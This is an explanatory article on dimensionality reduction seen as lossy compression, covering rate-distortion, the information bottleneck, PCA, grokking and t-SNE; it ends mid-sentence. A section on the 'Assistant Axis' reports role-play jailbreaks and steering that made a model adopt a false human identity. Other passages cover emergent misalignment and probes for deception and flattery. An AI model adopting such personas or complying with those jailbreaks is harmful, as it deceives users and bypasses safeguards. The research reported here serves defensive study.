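# Dimensionality reduction as lossy compression: what simplified representations keep and lose

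## Rate, distortion and representational capacity

Dimensionality reduction replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter one, chosen to preserve some stated property of the original. A statistician may use it to plot a fifty-column table in two dimensions, and a search engine may use it to store each document as a few hundred numbers. The shorter description often reveals a general pattern that was hard to see in the full data, but it nearly always discards information. The theory of lossy compression, a branch of information theory, provides terms for measuring what is kept and what is lost.

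A vector is a list of numbers, each called a coordinate. A representation is the vector a system uses to encode an input. A neural network produces a representation at each of its layers. A layer is made up of simple units, or neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the layer before. The numbers a layer computes for an input are its activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) describes them as a function that maps a text to a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of neurons. According to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), the input vector for one token (a word or a piece of one) has 2,048 coordinates in a small Llama language model and 16,384 in the largest.

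Nobody can interpret thousands of a network's activations one at a time, so researchers look for a shorter description that a person can check, often in terms of features such as "this text is a question". They hope to use this description to explain how the network reached an answer, or to steer the network by shifting its activations in a chosen direction.

Compression can be lossless or lossy. Lossless compression lets a program rebuild the original exactly. For example, if a row of a photograph contains 200 identical red dots, a program can store "200 red dots" instead of each dot. Lossy compression permanently discards some detail. The JPEG format drops fine variations in colour and brightness that the eye barely registers, which can shrink the file to a tenth of its size. Dimensionality reduction is nearly always lossy.

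### Counting information in bits

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) measures the information in a choice by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. If the logarithm is base 2, the unit is the bit. A teletype machine with 32 equally likely symbols produces five bits per symbol, since 2⁵ = 32. Real symbols are not equally likely, so a good code gives the common ones shorter signals. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English.

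Entropy extends the count to unequal probabilities. It is the average number of bits per outcome that the best lossless code needs in the long run:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits per toss, because its tosses are easier to predict.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells us about another:

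I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Suppose a friend reports the tosses of a fair coin and gets one in ten wrong, at random. The uncertainty about each toss is 1 bit before the report and 0.469 bits after it, the entropy of two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The report therefore carries 0.531 bits of information about the toss.

### The rate-distortion function

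A lossy code has two costs. The rate is the number of bits per input that the compressed description takes up. The distortion is the average error in the reconstruction X′ that someone makes from that description, and it needs a definition of error: the share of tosses that come out wrong, say, or the squared difference between two numbers. The rate alone is a poor guide to quality, since anyone can lower it by throwing details away. The rate-distortion function R(D) therefore asks for the smallest rate that keeps the distortion within a limit D:

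R(D) = min I(X;X′), over all reconstructions whose average distortion is at most D

Shannon formalised the trade-off between rate and distortion in 1959. According to IEEE's summary *Rate-distortion*, it underlies the JPEG image format and the MP3 audio format.

The earlier example of the unreliable friend already gives one value of R. A reconstruction of fair coin tosses that gets at most 10% of them wrong leaves at most 0.469 bits of uncertainty about each toss, so it must carry at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per toss. Hence R(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits per toss.

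The obvious way to compress 1,000 fair coin tosses, with about 100 errors allowed, is to record 800 and guess the rest. About half of the 200 guesses will be wrong, so this method needs 800 bits. Rate-distortion theory shows that about 531 bits are enough. A code can approach this limit by treating the 1,000 tosses as one block and keeping a list of reference sequences, spread out so that nearly every possible sequence differs from at least one of them in no more than about 100 places. The compressed description is the position of such a reference in the list. Roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ sequences lie that close to any one reference, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences in all, so a list of about 2⁵³¹ references is enough, and a position in it takes about 531 bits to record. The limit applies to long blocks, since a single toss can't be sent in half a bit.

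The first errors allowed reduce the rate the most. Allowing 1% of tosses to be wrong cuts the rate from 1 bit to 0.92 bits. At 25% the rate is down to 0.19 bits, and allowing more errors reduces it only a little further. It reaches zero at 50%, because guessing achieves that error rate with no description.

For a normally distributed quantity with variance σ², with squared error as the distortion, the rate-distortion function is R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) as long as D is below σ². Each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. When a vector has several such coordinates that are independent, the best code assigns its bits to those that vary most and may drop the rest, a rule known as reverse water-filling.

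### Choosing what counts as loss

Rate-distortion theory takes the definition of error as given. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) saw this as the theory's main weakness, arguing that anyone who picks the error measure arbitrarily is also deciding arbitrarily which features of the input to keep. In their example of recorded speech, a transcript keeps every word and needs far fewer bits than the sound wave, but it is a poor compression if the goal is to identify the speaker.

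Their remedy is to name a second variable Y, the target, and to keep only what the input says about it. Write Z for the compressed version of X. The information bottleneck looks for the Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where the first term is the rate, the second is the information that Z retains about the target, and β sets the exchange rate between them. At β = 0 the best Z assigns every input to the same point. As β grows, finer and finer distinctions become worth their cost.

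A toy version of the speech example shows how the choice of target Y changes the score of the same code. Each recording X is one of two words spoken by one of two people, with all four combinations equally likely, so X has 2 bits. Z keeps the word and drops the speaker, at a rate of 1 bit. If Y is the word, Z retains all the relevant information and the objective is 1 − β, which is better than the score of 0 for discarding everything whenever β exceeds 1. If Y is the speaker, Z retains no relevant information and scores 1, which is worse than discarding everything.

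The error measure here follows from the mathematics, so no one has to choose it by hand. The error from assigning an input x to a code z is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|z), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Two inputs that give the same probabilities for Y can therefore share a code without adding any error, however different they look.

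The method does not get rid of the arbitrary choice, though. It moves the choice to Y, where it is at least easy to see. Someone who simplifies a network's activations could take Y to be the network's own next output, or a set of labels that people find meaningful, and the two targets can call for different simplifications. Tishby and colleagues also assume that the joint probabilities of X and Y are known, when in practice there are only samples to estimate them from. (Whether deep networks compress their inputs in this sense as they train is a matter of dispute.)

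### Dimensions are not bits

Reducing a representation from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 does not necessarily remove three quarters of the information. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, gives an example. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels at 8 bits per pixel takes 32,768 bits, and so does a vector of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each. The dimension falls by a factor of four, but the storage stays the same. For a 16 × 16 patch, the same vector has 128 bits available for every pixel, so it would be odd to call the vector a compression.

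The number of dimensions means even less when the coordinates are exact real numbers. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.1357… and 0.2468… gives 0.12345678…, a single number from which both originals can be recovered. This works for any number of coordinates because an exact real number has infinitely many digits and can hold unlimited information. For the same reason, losses can no longer be compared in plain bits. *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013) groups rounding with dimensionality reduction because either can destroy infinitely many bits of real-valued data, and it proposes a relative measure of loss instead.

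Continuous signals can be measured in bits once precision is limited. In the last instalment of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon did this by dividing the range of values into small cells and treating the signal as discrete. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi defined information dimension by how fast entropy grows as the cells shrink, in bits gained per extra bit of precision. An ordinary continuous coordinate has dimension 1. *Compression-Based Compressed Sensing* (2016) notes that a coordinate has dimension p if it takes a continuous value with probability p and is exactly zero otherwise. Ten independent coordinates that are each nonzero a tenth of the time therefore have a total dimension of 1.

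Noise similarly limits how much information a coordinate can convey. If Gaussian noise is added before the coordinate is read, the limit is ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A signal with a thousand times the power of the noise can convey at most about 5 bits, however many digits the computer stores.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Some parameter values do allow collisions, where two prompts produce the same activations, but random initialisation has probability zero of choosing them, and a finite number of ordinary training steps does not lead to them. Billions of comparisons across six models turned up no collisions. The paper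 also gives an algorithm that rebuilds the prompt from one layer's activations by trying tokens from the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the observed activations exactly.

So a layer's activations lose no information about the prompt, but this result depends largely on having their exact values. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the rounding of values to a coarse grid, as a way to create collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the theorem to a model's output probabilities, notes that real models compute with finite-precision numbers throughout. The recovery algorithm also needs a working copy of the model and the activations at every position. Even when a procedure can extract a fact from the activations, that is weak evidence that the rest of the network uses it.

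### Four meanings of capacity

"Capacity" has several established meanings in this field. Pereg lists uses that refer to the number of functions a network could compute, or to how many arbitrary labels it could memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures the storage in a model's weights by training on random sequences of known information content, and finds 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Representational capacity instead refers to how many distinctions the vector for one input can hold so that a stated kind of reader can recover them. This definition still covers four different quantities.

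A vector with d coordinates can vary along exactly d independent directions. The number of directions is the easiest kind of capacity to count, but it ignores precision. Actual sets of vectors often vary along far fewer directions, and estimates of effective dimension try to measure how many.

The most a vector can store, in bits, is the number of coordinates multiplied by the bits in each. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits hold 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. To test how much of this capacity a language model could use, they froze the model, adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it, and recorded the longest text reproduced with over 99% of its tokens correct. Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have this size, reproduced 512 tokens of book text and 316 of randomly chosen words. The model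 could have predicted some of the book text from the patterns of English it had learned. Excluding those tokens, the vector contributed about 426, or 22% of the theoretical maximum. Pythia-1.4B, an older model with a similar theoretical capacity, reproduced 160 tokens of book text. The shortfall evidently comes from the model that decodes the vector, since a vector of that size has room for much more. Even Llama's result is a best case, because the researchers optimized a separate vector for each text, which ordinary encoders don't do.

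*Retrievable subsets.* A search engine that stores each document as a vector does not need to reconstruct the documents. It needs to put the right ones on top. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, count a set of k documents as retrievable if some query vector scores every one of them above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. For all vectors of length 1, they prove that every k-document subset of n documents can be retrievable only if

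number of subsets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With a gap of 0.2, representing all pairs from 100 documents takes at least 4 dimensions, and representing all sets of 100 from a million documents takes at least 425. The gap plays the same role here as precision does for bits. As the gap shrinks to zero, the bound stops ruling out any number of dimensions.

Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, such as how positive its sentiment is. They suppose that each of m features has its own direction, that the activations are the sum of those directions weighted by the features' values, and that at most k features are active in any one text. If the decoder can be any function, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover all the values. A linear decoder, which reads each feature as a fixed weighted sum of the activations, needs at least on the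 order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions to keep every error below a set tolerance, and on the order of k² log m is enough. Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed with an unrestricted decoder and nearly quadruples them with a linear one. With either decoder, the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there can be far more features than dimensions.

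Researchers commonly use linear decoders to look for features in activations. A neuron in the next layer is barely more powerful than a linear decoder. It takes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, and Garg and colleagues show that the constant and the function do not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store. Activations may therefore contain a feature that an elaborate decoder can recover perfectly but the next layer cannot extract in a single step.

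## Principal component analysis, by hand and in a language model

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the most common method of dimensionality reduction. It defines loss as squared error and finds the directions that minimize it. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026), a primer on recordings of brain activity, describes the procedure geometrically. Each measured signal is an axis, and each observation is a point in the resulting space. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as signals. Keeping only the first k components reduces each observation to k coordinates, called its scores.

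### A worked example

Suppose a device records four numbers at a time. They are normally distributed with mean zero, and the first two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix has each number's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

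A principal component is an eigenvector of this matrix, a direction that the matrix scales without turning. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (9, 9, 0, 0), so the direction in which x₁ and x₂ rise together has variance 9. Multiplying by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives (4, −4, 0, 0), so the direction in which one rises as the other falls has variance 4. The x₃ and x₄ axes are already principal components, with variances 1 and 0.25.

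The four variances add up to 14.25, the same total as the diagonal of the table. The first component accounts for 63.2% of it, the second for 28.1%, the third for 7.0% and the fourth for 1.8%. The first two together keep 91.2% of the variance. The reconstruction sets the other two to zero, so the distortion is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 per observation.

For the reading (5, 1, 0.8, −0.3), the first two scores are (5 + 1)/√2 = 4.24 and (5 − 1)/√2 = 2.83. Reconstructing the reading from both scores gives (5, 1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.73. Using only the first score gives (3, 3, 0, 0), which keeps the average of the first two numbers but loses the difference between them, and the squared error rises to 8.73.

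### The singular value decomposition

In practice, programs usually skip the covariance matrix and work on the data directly. They subtract the mean from each column of a data matrix X, which has one row per observation, and factor the result as

X = U S Vᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition (SVD). The columns of V are the principal directions, and U multiplied by S gives the scores. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values in decreasing order. Each singular value is the square root of the number of observations times the variance along its direction. For 100 readings from the device, with sample variances of exactly 9, 4, 1 and 0.25, the singular values are 30, 20, 10 and 5. Any matrix has an SVD, and researchers have used it both to summarise activations and to simplify the attention step in a transformer.

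Keeping only the k largest singular values in the decomposition approximates the data using k directions. By the Eckart-Young theorem, which Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936, no other matrix of rank k has a lower total squared error, so no other linear projection to k dimensions does either. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. Here that is 10² + 5² = 125 over 100 readings, or 1.25 per reading, as before.

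Any projection onto k dimensions captures a fraction of each principal direction, between 0 and 1, and these fractions add up to k. The variance it keeps is the sum of the principal variances, each multiplied by its fraction. This sum is largest when the fraction is 1 for the k largest variances and 0 for the rest, as it is in PCA. With k = 1 in the example, PCA has a distortion of 5.25, while projecting onto x₁, one of the numbers the device recorded, has a distortion of 7.75.

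The guarantee holds only for squared error and linear projections, and the solution may not be unique. If two directions have the same variance, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they span works equally well, so the individual components may be meaningless even when the plane is meaningful.

### Fewer directions or fewer bits

PCA minimises error for a given number of coordinates, while reverse water-filling minimises it for a given number of bits, so the two can compress the same source differently. Reverse water-filling sets a common error level θ. It encodes each direction whose variance exceeds θ with just enough precision to reduce its error to θ, and drops the others.

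For a total distortion of 1.25, the right level is θ = 1/3. The first three directions each contribute an error of 1/3. The fourth has a variance of 0.25, which is below θ, so all of it becomes error. Each of the first three directions needs ½ log₂(variance/θ) bits, which comes to 2.38, 1.79 and 0.79 bits, or about 4.96 bits per reading in total.

Two-component PCA reaches the same distortion only if it stores both scores exactly, which would take unlimited bits. With 4.96 bits, its distortion could be no lower than 1.63. The error would then be only 0.19 in each of the two leading directions but 1 in the third. Moving some bits to the third direction would reduce the total distortion, because an extra bit helps more where the error is large. Dropping coordinates therefore does not use the fewest bits for a given distortion. Two directions are enough only when the permitted distortion is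 at least 3.25, the point at which θ reaches 1.

### Counting the directions in use

"How many dimensions do these data really have?" is a natural question, but the eigenvalues of the example don't settle it. An analyst who wants 90% of the variance needs two components, and one who wants 95% needs three. Two common estimates of effective dimension avoid choosing a threshold. The participation ratio divides the square of the summed variances by the sum of their squares:

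PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 14.25² / 98.06 = 2.07

As *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) explains, the ratio equals the number of directions when all of them carry the same variance, and it approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. The other estimate treats each direction's share of the variance, pᵢ, as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy, with natural logarithms:

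exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) = exp(0.904) = 2.47

The participation ratio is lower because squaring the variances gives the small ones less weight. Removing the fourth direction would only lower it from 2.07 to 2.00, while the entropy-based estimate would drop from 2.47 to 2.29. Neither estimate is a measure of how many directions can be deleted safely.

They are more useful for comparing sets of vectors of the same kind. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the participation ratio to study language models that are trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, and then misbehave on unrelated questions. They gave 1,000 role-playing prompts to three versions of the model Qwen3-235B and recorded one vector per prompt at each of its 94 layers. At the final layer, the version trained on insecure code had a participation ratio 10.5% below that of the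 original. A control version trained on secure code showed part of this drop too, leaving a difference of about 7 percentage points between the two trained versions. Averaged over all layers, that difference was only half a point.

Shifting all the persona vectors by the same amount, or rescaling them all equally, leaves the participation ratio unchanged. A uniform move towards a darker character therefore could not explain the lower figure, which means that the personas had lost some of their variety. Each condition had only one training run, so another run might give a noticeably different number.

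### When the important direction varies little

Now suppose each reading from the device has a label, "yes" if x₄ is positive and "no" otherwise. The three largest components keep 98.2% of the variance but contain no information about the label, so a classifier that uses them is right half the time. The direction that PCA discards first, with 1.8% of the variance, determines the label exactly. In information bottleneck terms, the compressed version retains zero bits about the target, although a single coordinate could have retained the full bit.

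PCA fails here because it never uses the label. Its result also depends on the units. If x₄ is a length in centimetres, converting it to millimetres raises its variance from 0.25 to 25 and makes it the first component, with 64% of the total variance. Analysts often avoid this by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, which treats all the measurements as equally important. Inside a neural network the units are shared, but a later layer can multiply a low-variance feature by a large weight, so that feature can still decide the output.

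Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It learned both perfectly, including on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. A plot of the top principal components shows clear clusters for the linear feature and no visible trace of the nonlinear one, though the network uses both in the same way.

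The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed it. Nonlinear features can also take several non-equivalent forms, which spreads their variance over more directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports these experiments, raises the possibility that the most interesting signals in a brain also lie in low-variance components.

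A direct test on a language model is to delete the small components from its activations and run the rest of the model on what remains. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, did this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 whose activations have 768 coordinates, by projecting the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their largest principal components. Salfati measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower perplexity is better.

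| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Losing a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. Salfati, who works at a company that develops compression methods, proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. But Salfati also finds that sensitivity is about the same in every direction, so by this formula importance would be as concentrated as the variance.

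*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a likelier explanation. It reports that the first component of GPT-2's activations holds 96.66% of the variance across all tokens, but only 3.89% when the first token of each text is left out. Most of the variance evidently comes from how far the first token's activations lie from those of other tokens. A projection can therefore keep 95% of the variance by preserving the difference between a few unusual vectors and the rest, while erasing most of what distinguishes the other tokens. Leaving out the first token doesn't always reduce the first component's share this much. In Pythia-160M, another small model, it still holds 88%.

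### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that compresses a vector to k numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the vector approximately from them. If both are linear and training minimises squared error, the best result uses the same k-dimensional subspace as PCA, by the Eckart-Young theorem. The coordinates may differ from PCA's because training doesn't require the axes to be perpendicular or ordered by variance.

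A deep autoencoder adds nonlinear layers and can represent curved patterns. Points spaced evenly around a circle have equal variance in two directions, so one-component PCA loses half the variance. A nonlinear encoder can store each point's angle instead, and a nonlinear decoder can turn the angle back into a point on the circle. However, training may settle on a poor solution, and the coordinates are harder to interpret. As with PCA, training a deep autoencoder on squared error does not favor encoding x₄ in any of its k numbers if encoding the other directions reduces the error more.

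Getting around that requires some information about what matters. Abdelaleem (2024), in *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets*, studied two datasets that describe the same events, such as neural activity and behaviour. Reducing them together, so that each in effect serves as the target for the other, captured what they share better than reducing each separately, and it needed less data.

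### Circles in networks that learned modular addition

PCA has nevertheless revealed patterns in neural networks that nobody designed. A well-known case from 2022 involves modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. With 53 numbers on the clock, 50 + 10 gives 7.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a small transformer on this task. The network represented each of the 53 numbers as an embedding, a learned vector with 256 coordinates. It soon answered every training example correctly but failed on sums it had not seen. Much later it began to get those right too, a delayed improvement researchers call grokking. While the network was only memorising, a PCA plot of the embeddings showed no structure. When it reached perfect accuracy on new sums, the numbers formed a circle when plotted on the first two components. The entropy-based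 effective dimension rose until that point and then fell sharply.

A circle suits the task because turning by one angle and then by another is the same as adding the angles, and a full turn brings the hand back to the start. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) gives the formula. A circle of frequency k places the number t, out of p numbers in all, at the point

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

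Liu and colleagues use a simpler model of ordinary addition to show how regular spacing lets a network generalise. The model's answer depends only on the sum of the two embeddings. If it has learned that 6 + 8 is 14, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, it must also give 14 for 5 + 9, even if that problem was not in its training data.

These networks often use several circles of different frequencies at once. Each circle takes up two components of similar variance, and in one network that *Survival of the Fittest Representation* examines, only the first ten components are of significant size. PCA ranks components by variance alone, so it can place halves of two different circles next to each other.

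This appears to explain some puzzling plots in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which found networks whose leading components traced a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The paper used a circularity score to exclude these networks and left them for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiments and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, to each component. It found that the odd shapes came from plotting components of different frequencies against each other.

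Fourier analysis therefore shows the circles more cleanly, but unlike PCA, it requires someone to suspect a periodic pattern and know the order of the numbers. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) provides further evidence for the cyclic structure that doesn't rely on PCA plots. It used persistent homology, a method for finding loops in a cloud of points, to detect the structure as it emerged during training.

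A PCA plot shows less about how the network uses the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* distinguished two procedures that both start from circular embeddings: one adds the angles, and the other works with the average of the two points. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) applied PCA to groups of first-layer neurons in both kinds of network. In each case, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and plotting the data on them gave a similar disc.

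The absence of a pattern is even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues caution that no dimensionality reduction method is certain to find existing structure. When they projected the untrained embeddings onto the principal directions from the end of training, some of the structure needed for generalisation was already there, but PCA on the untrained embeddings could not identify it.

### The Assistant Axis

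Researchers can recognise the circle as the right answer because modular addition has a known solution, but nobody has a formula for the character that a chatbot adopts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to look for the main ways these characters differ inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

The researchers drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five instructions for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in character. To get role vectors, the researchers averaged the activations of a middle layer over all the tokens in the answers that were at least partly in character. A role could have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-playing, so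 each of the three models had between 377 and 463 vectors. The researchers then subtracted the mean from each model's vectors and ran PCA. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the result, calls this space of personas "remarkably low-dimensional". That is fair for Gemma, but Llama needs almost five times as many components. A few hundred vectors can also span at most a few hundred dimensions, and in every model the counted components leave out 30% of the variation between roles.

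The first component was much the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie at the other. The roles' positions along this component correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. The researchers also recorded a vector for each model in its default role, the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be. This vector fell 3% of the way in from the edge of the first component and in the middle range of the next nine. The researchers therefore interpret the first component as a measure of how close a model is to its default Assistant character.

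The later components are harder to name. The second seems to run from collective beings to individuals in Qwen and Llama but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma, and the third differs even more between models. Other studies have found leading components with familiar meanings. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed vectors for 385 personality traits and found two main components, with 37% and 22% of the variance. They resemble the intellectual and social dimensions that psychologists found in people's judgments of trait words in 1968. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) analysed 171 emotion vectors and found that the first component runs from pleasant to unpleasant, with 26.7% of the variance, and the second from calm to agitated, with 13.4%. The third has 11.6%, nearly as much as the second, so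 keeping only two dimensions is a rather arbitrary choice.

Giving a component a plausible name doesn't establish that the model uses that component. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the default vector minus the average of the vectors for full role-playing, then added multiples of it to the activations at every token while the model wrote. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally identified itself as Qwen. With its activations pushed away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

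Pushing towards the Assistant end significantly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreaks in this test tell the model to play a character who would help with a harmful request. Without the push, they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time.

A constant push also affects conversations in which nothing is wrong, so the researchers developed a gentler version, activation capping. If h is the vector of activations, v the axis and τ a chosen floor, the rule is

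h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 5. A vector at position 6 stays as it is. A vector at position 3 moves up by 2, and its other directions do not change. With the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded earlier, capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not suffer. The researchers selected the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, so a fresh set might show a somewhat smaller benefit.

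This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, but less direct evidence for PCA, because the vector Lu and colleagues used was a difference of averages, which required knowing which answers came from the default Assistant. The first principal component points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction). Steering with it had similar effects, but capping along it prevented fewer harmful responses. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older version of one of the models, the default Assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. For that reason, they recommend the difference of averages, although PCA helped them find the axis.

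### What the discarded components might hold

Much of the compression in the Assistant Axis study happened before PCA, because averaging over hundreds of answers removes whatever varies between questions or between words. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations. The researchers suspect that the rest relates to the content and syntax of the responses, which is plausible, though they did not test it. They also expect that their list of roles missed some dimensions of character, and think the model may represent part of the Assistant nonlinearly or in its weights, where PCA on activations would not find it.

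The main axis alone also leaves out distinctions that matter for safety. In another experiment with the jailbreak questions, Lu and colleagues had a model adopt a role in its first answer and then asked it for something harmful. The model's position on the axis after the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies, so it explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often, so the difference between them must lie mostly in other directions.

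Discarding information can also help for some purposes. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect deception and flattery from a model's activations. Such classifiers often rely on quirks of their training dataset and fail on others. They built role vectors for honest and deceptive characters, and for blunt and flattering ones, and restricted the classifiers to the top three principal components of these vectors. For most pairs of datasets, a restricted classifier trained on one did better on the other than a classifier with access to all the activations. It sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. The experiments used two fairly small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

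## Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

A plot of the first two principal components shows the largest differences in the data, but points that differ in smaller ways often overlap. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) are instead designed to place every data point on a flat map so that points with similar vectors end up close together. Biologists use these maps to chart cells, and AI researchers use them to examine the representations inside neural networks. The maps often show sharply separated clusters, and researchers disagree about how much of that pattern is in the data.

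### How t-SNE builds a map

The method comes from *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). It begins by turning distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points, the sum runs over every point except i, and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i extends. If σᵢ is 1 and the other points lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

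The user controls σᵢ by choosing a perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy, in bits, of these probabilities. It measures a point's effective number of neighbours. In the example it is 1.7, and doubling σᵢ would raise it to 2.8. Users typically set it between 5 and 50. The program finds a separate σᵢ for each point that gives the chosen perplexity, so neighbourhoods are small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points to get a single probability pᵢⱼ for each pair.

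On the map, each pair has a probability qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). Starting from random positions, the program moves the points little by little to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together. A pair of true neighbours with p = 0.01 that the map places far apart, at q = 0.0001, adds 0.046 to the total. Placing two unrelated points side by side increases the loss only indirectly, by leaving less probability for real neighbours. t-SNE therefore does much more to keep neighbours together than to keep other distances in proportion.

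Van der Maaten and Hinton used t-SNE to make a two-dimensional map of 6,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The ten digits separated almost perfectly, although the program did not use the labels. In one version, guessing a digit from its nearest neighbour on the map gave an error rate of 5.13%, against 5.75% when using all 784 pixels.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP starts from a network of neighbours. As McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) in *UMAP* describe it, the program links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight

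w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

where ρ is the distance to the point's nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is. If the link has weight 0.8 from one end and 0.5 from the other, UMAP combines them as 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The layout step minimises a cross-entropy between these weights and similar weights v computed from the map:

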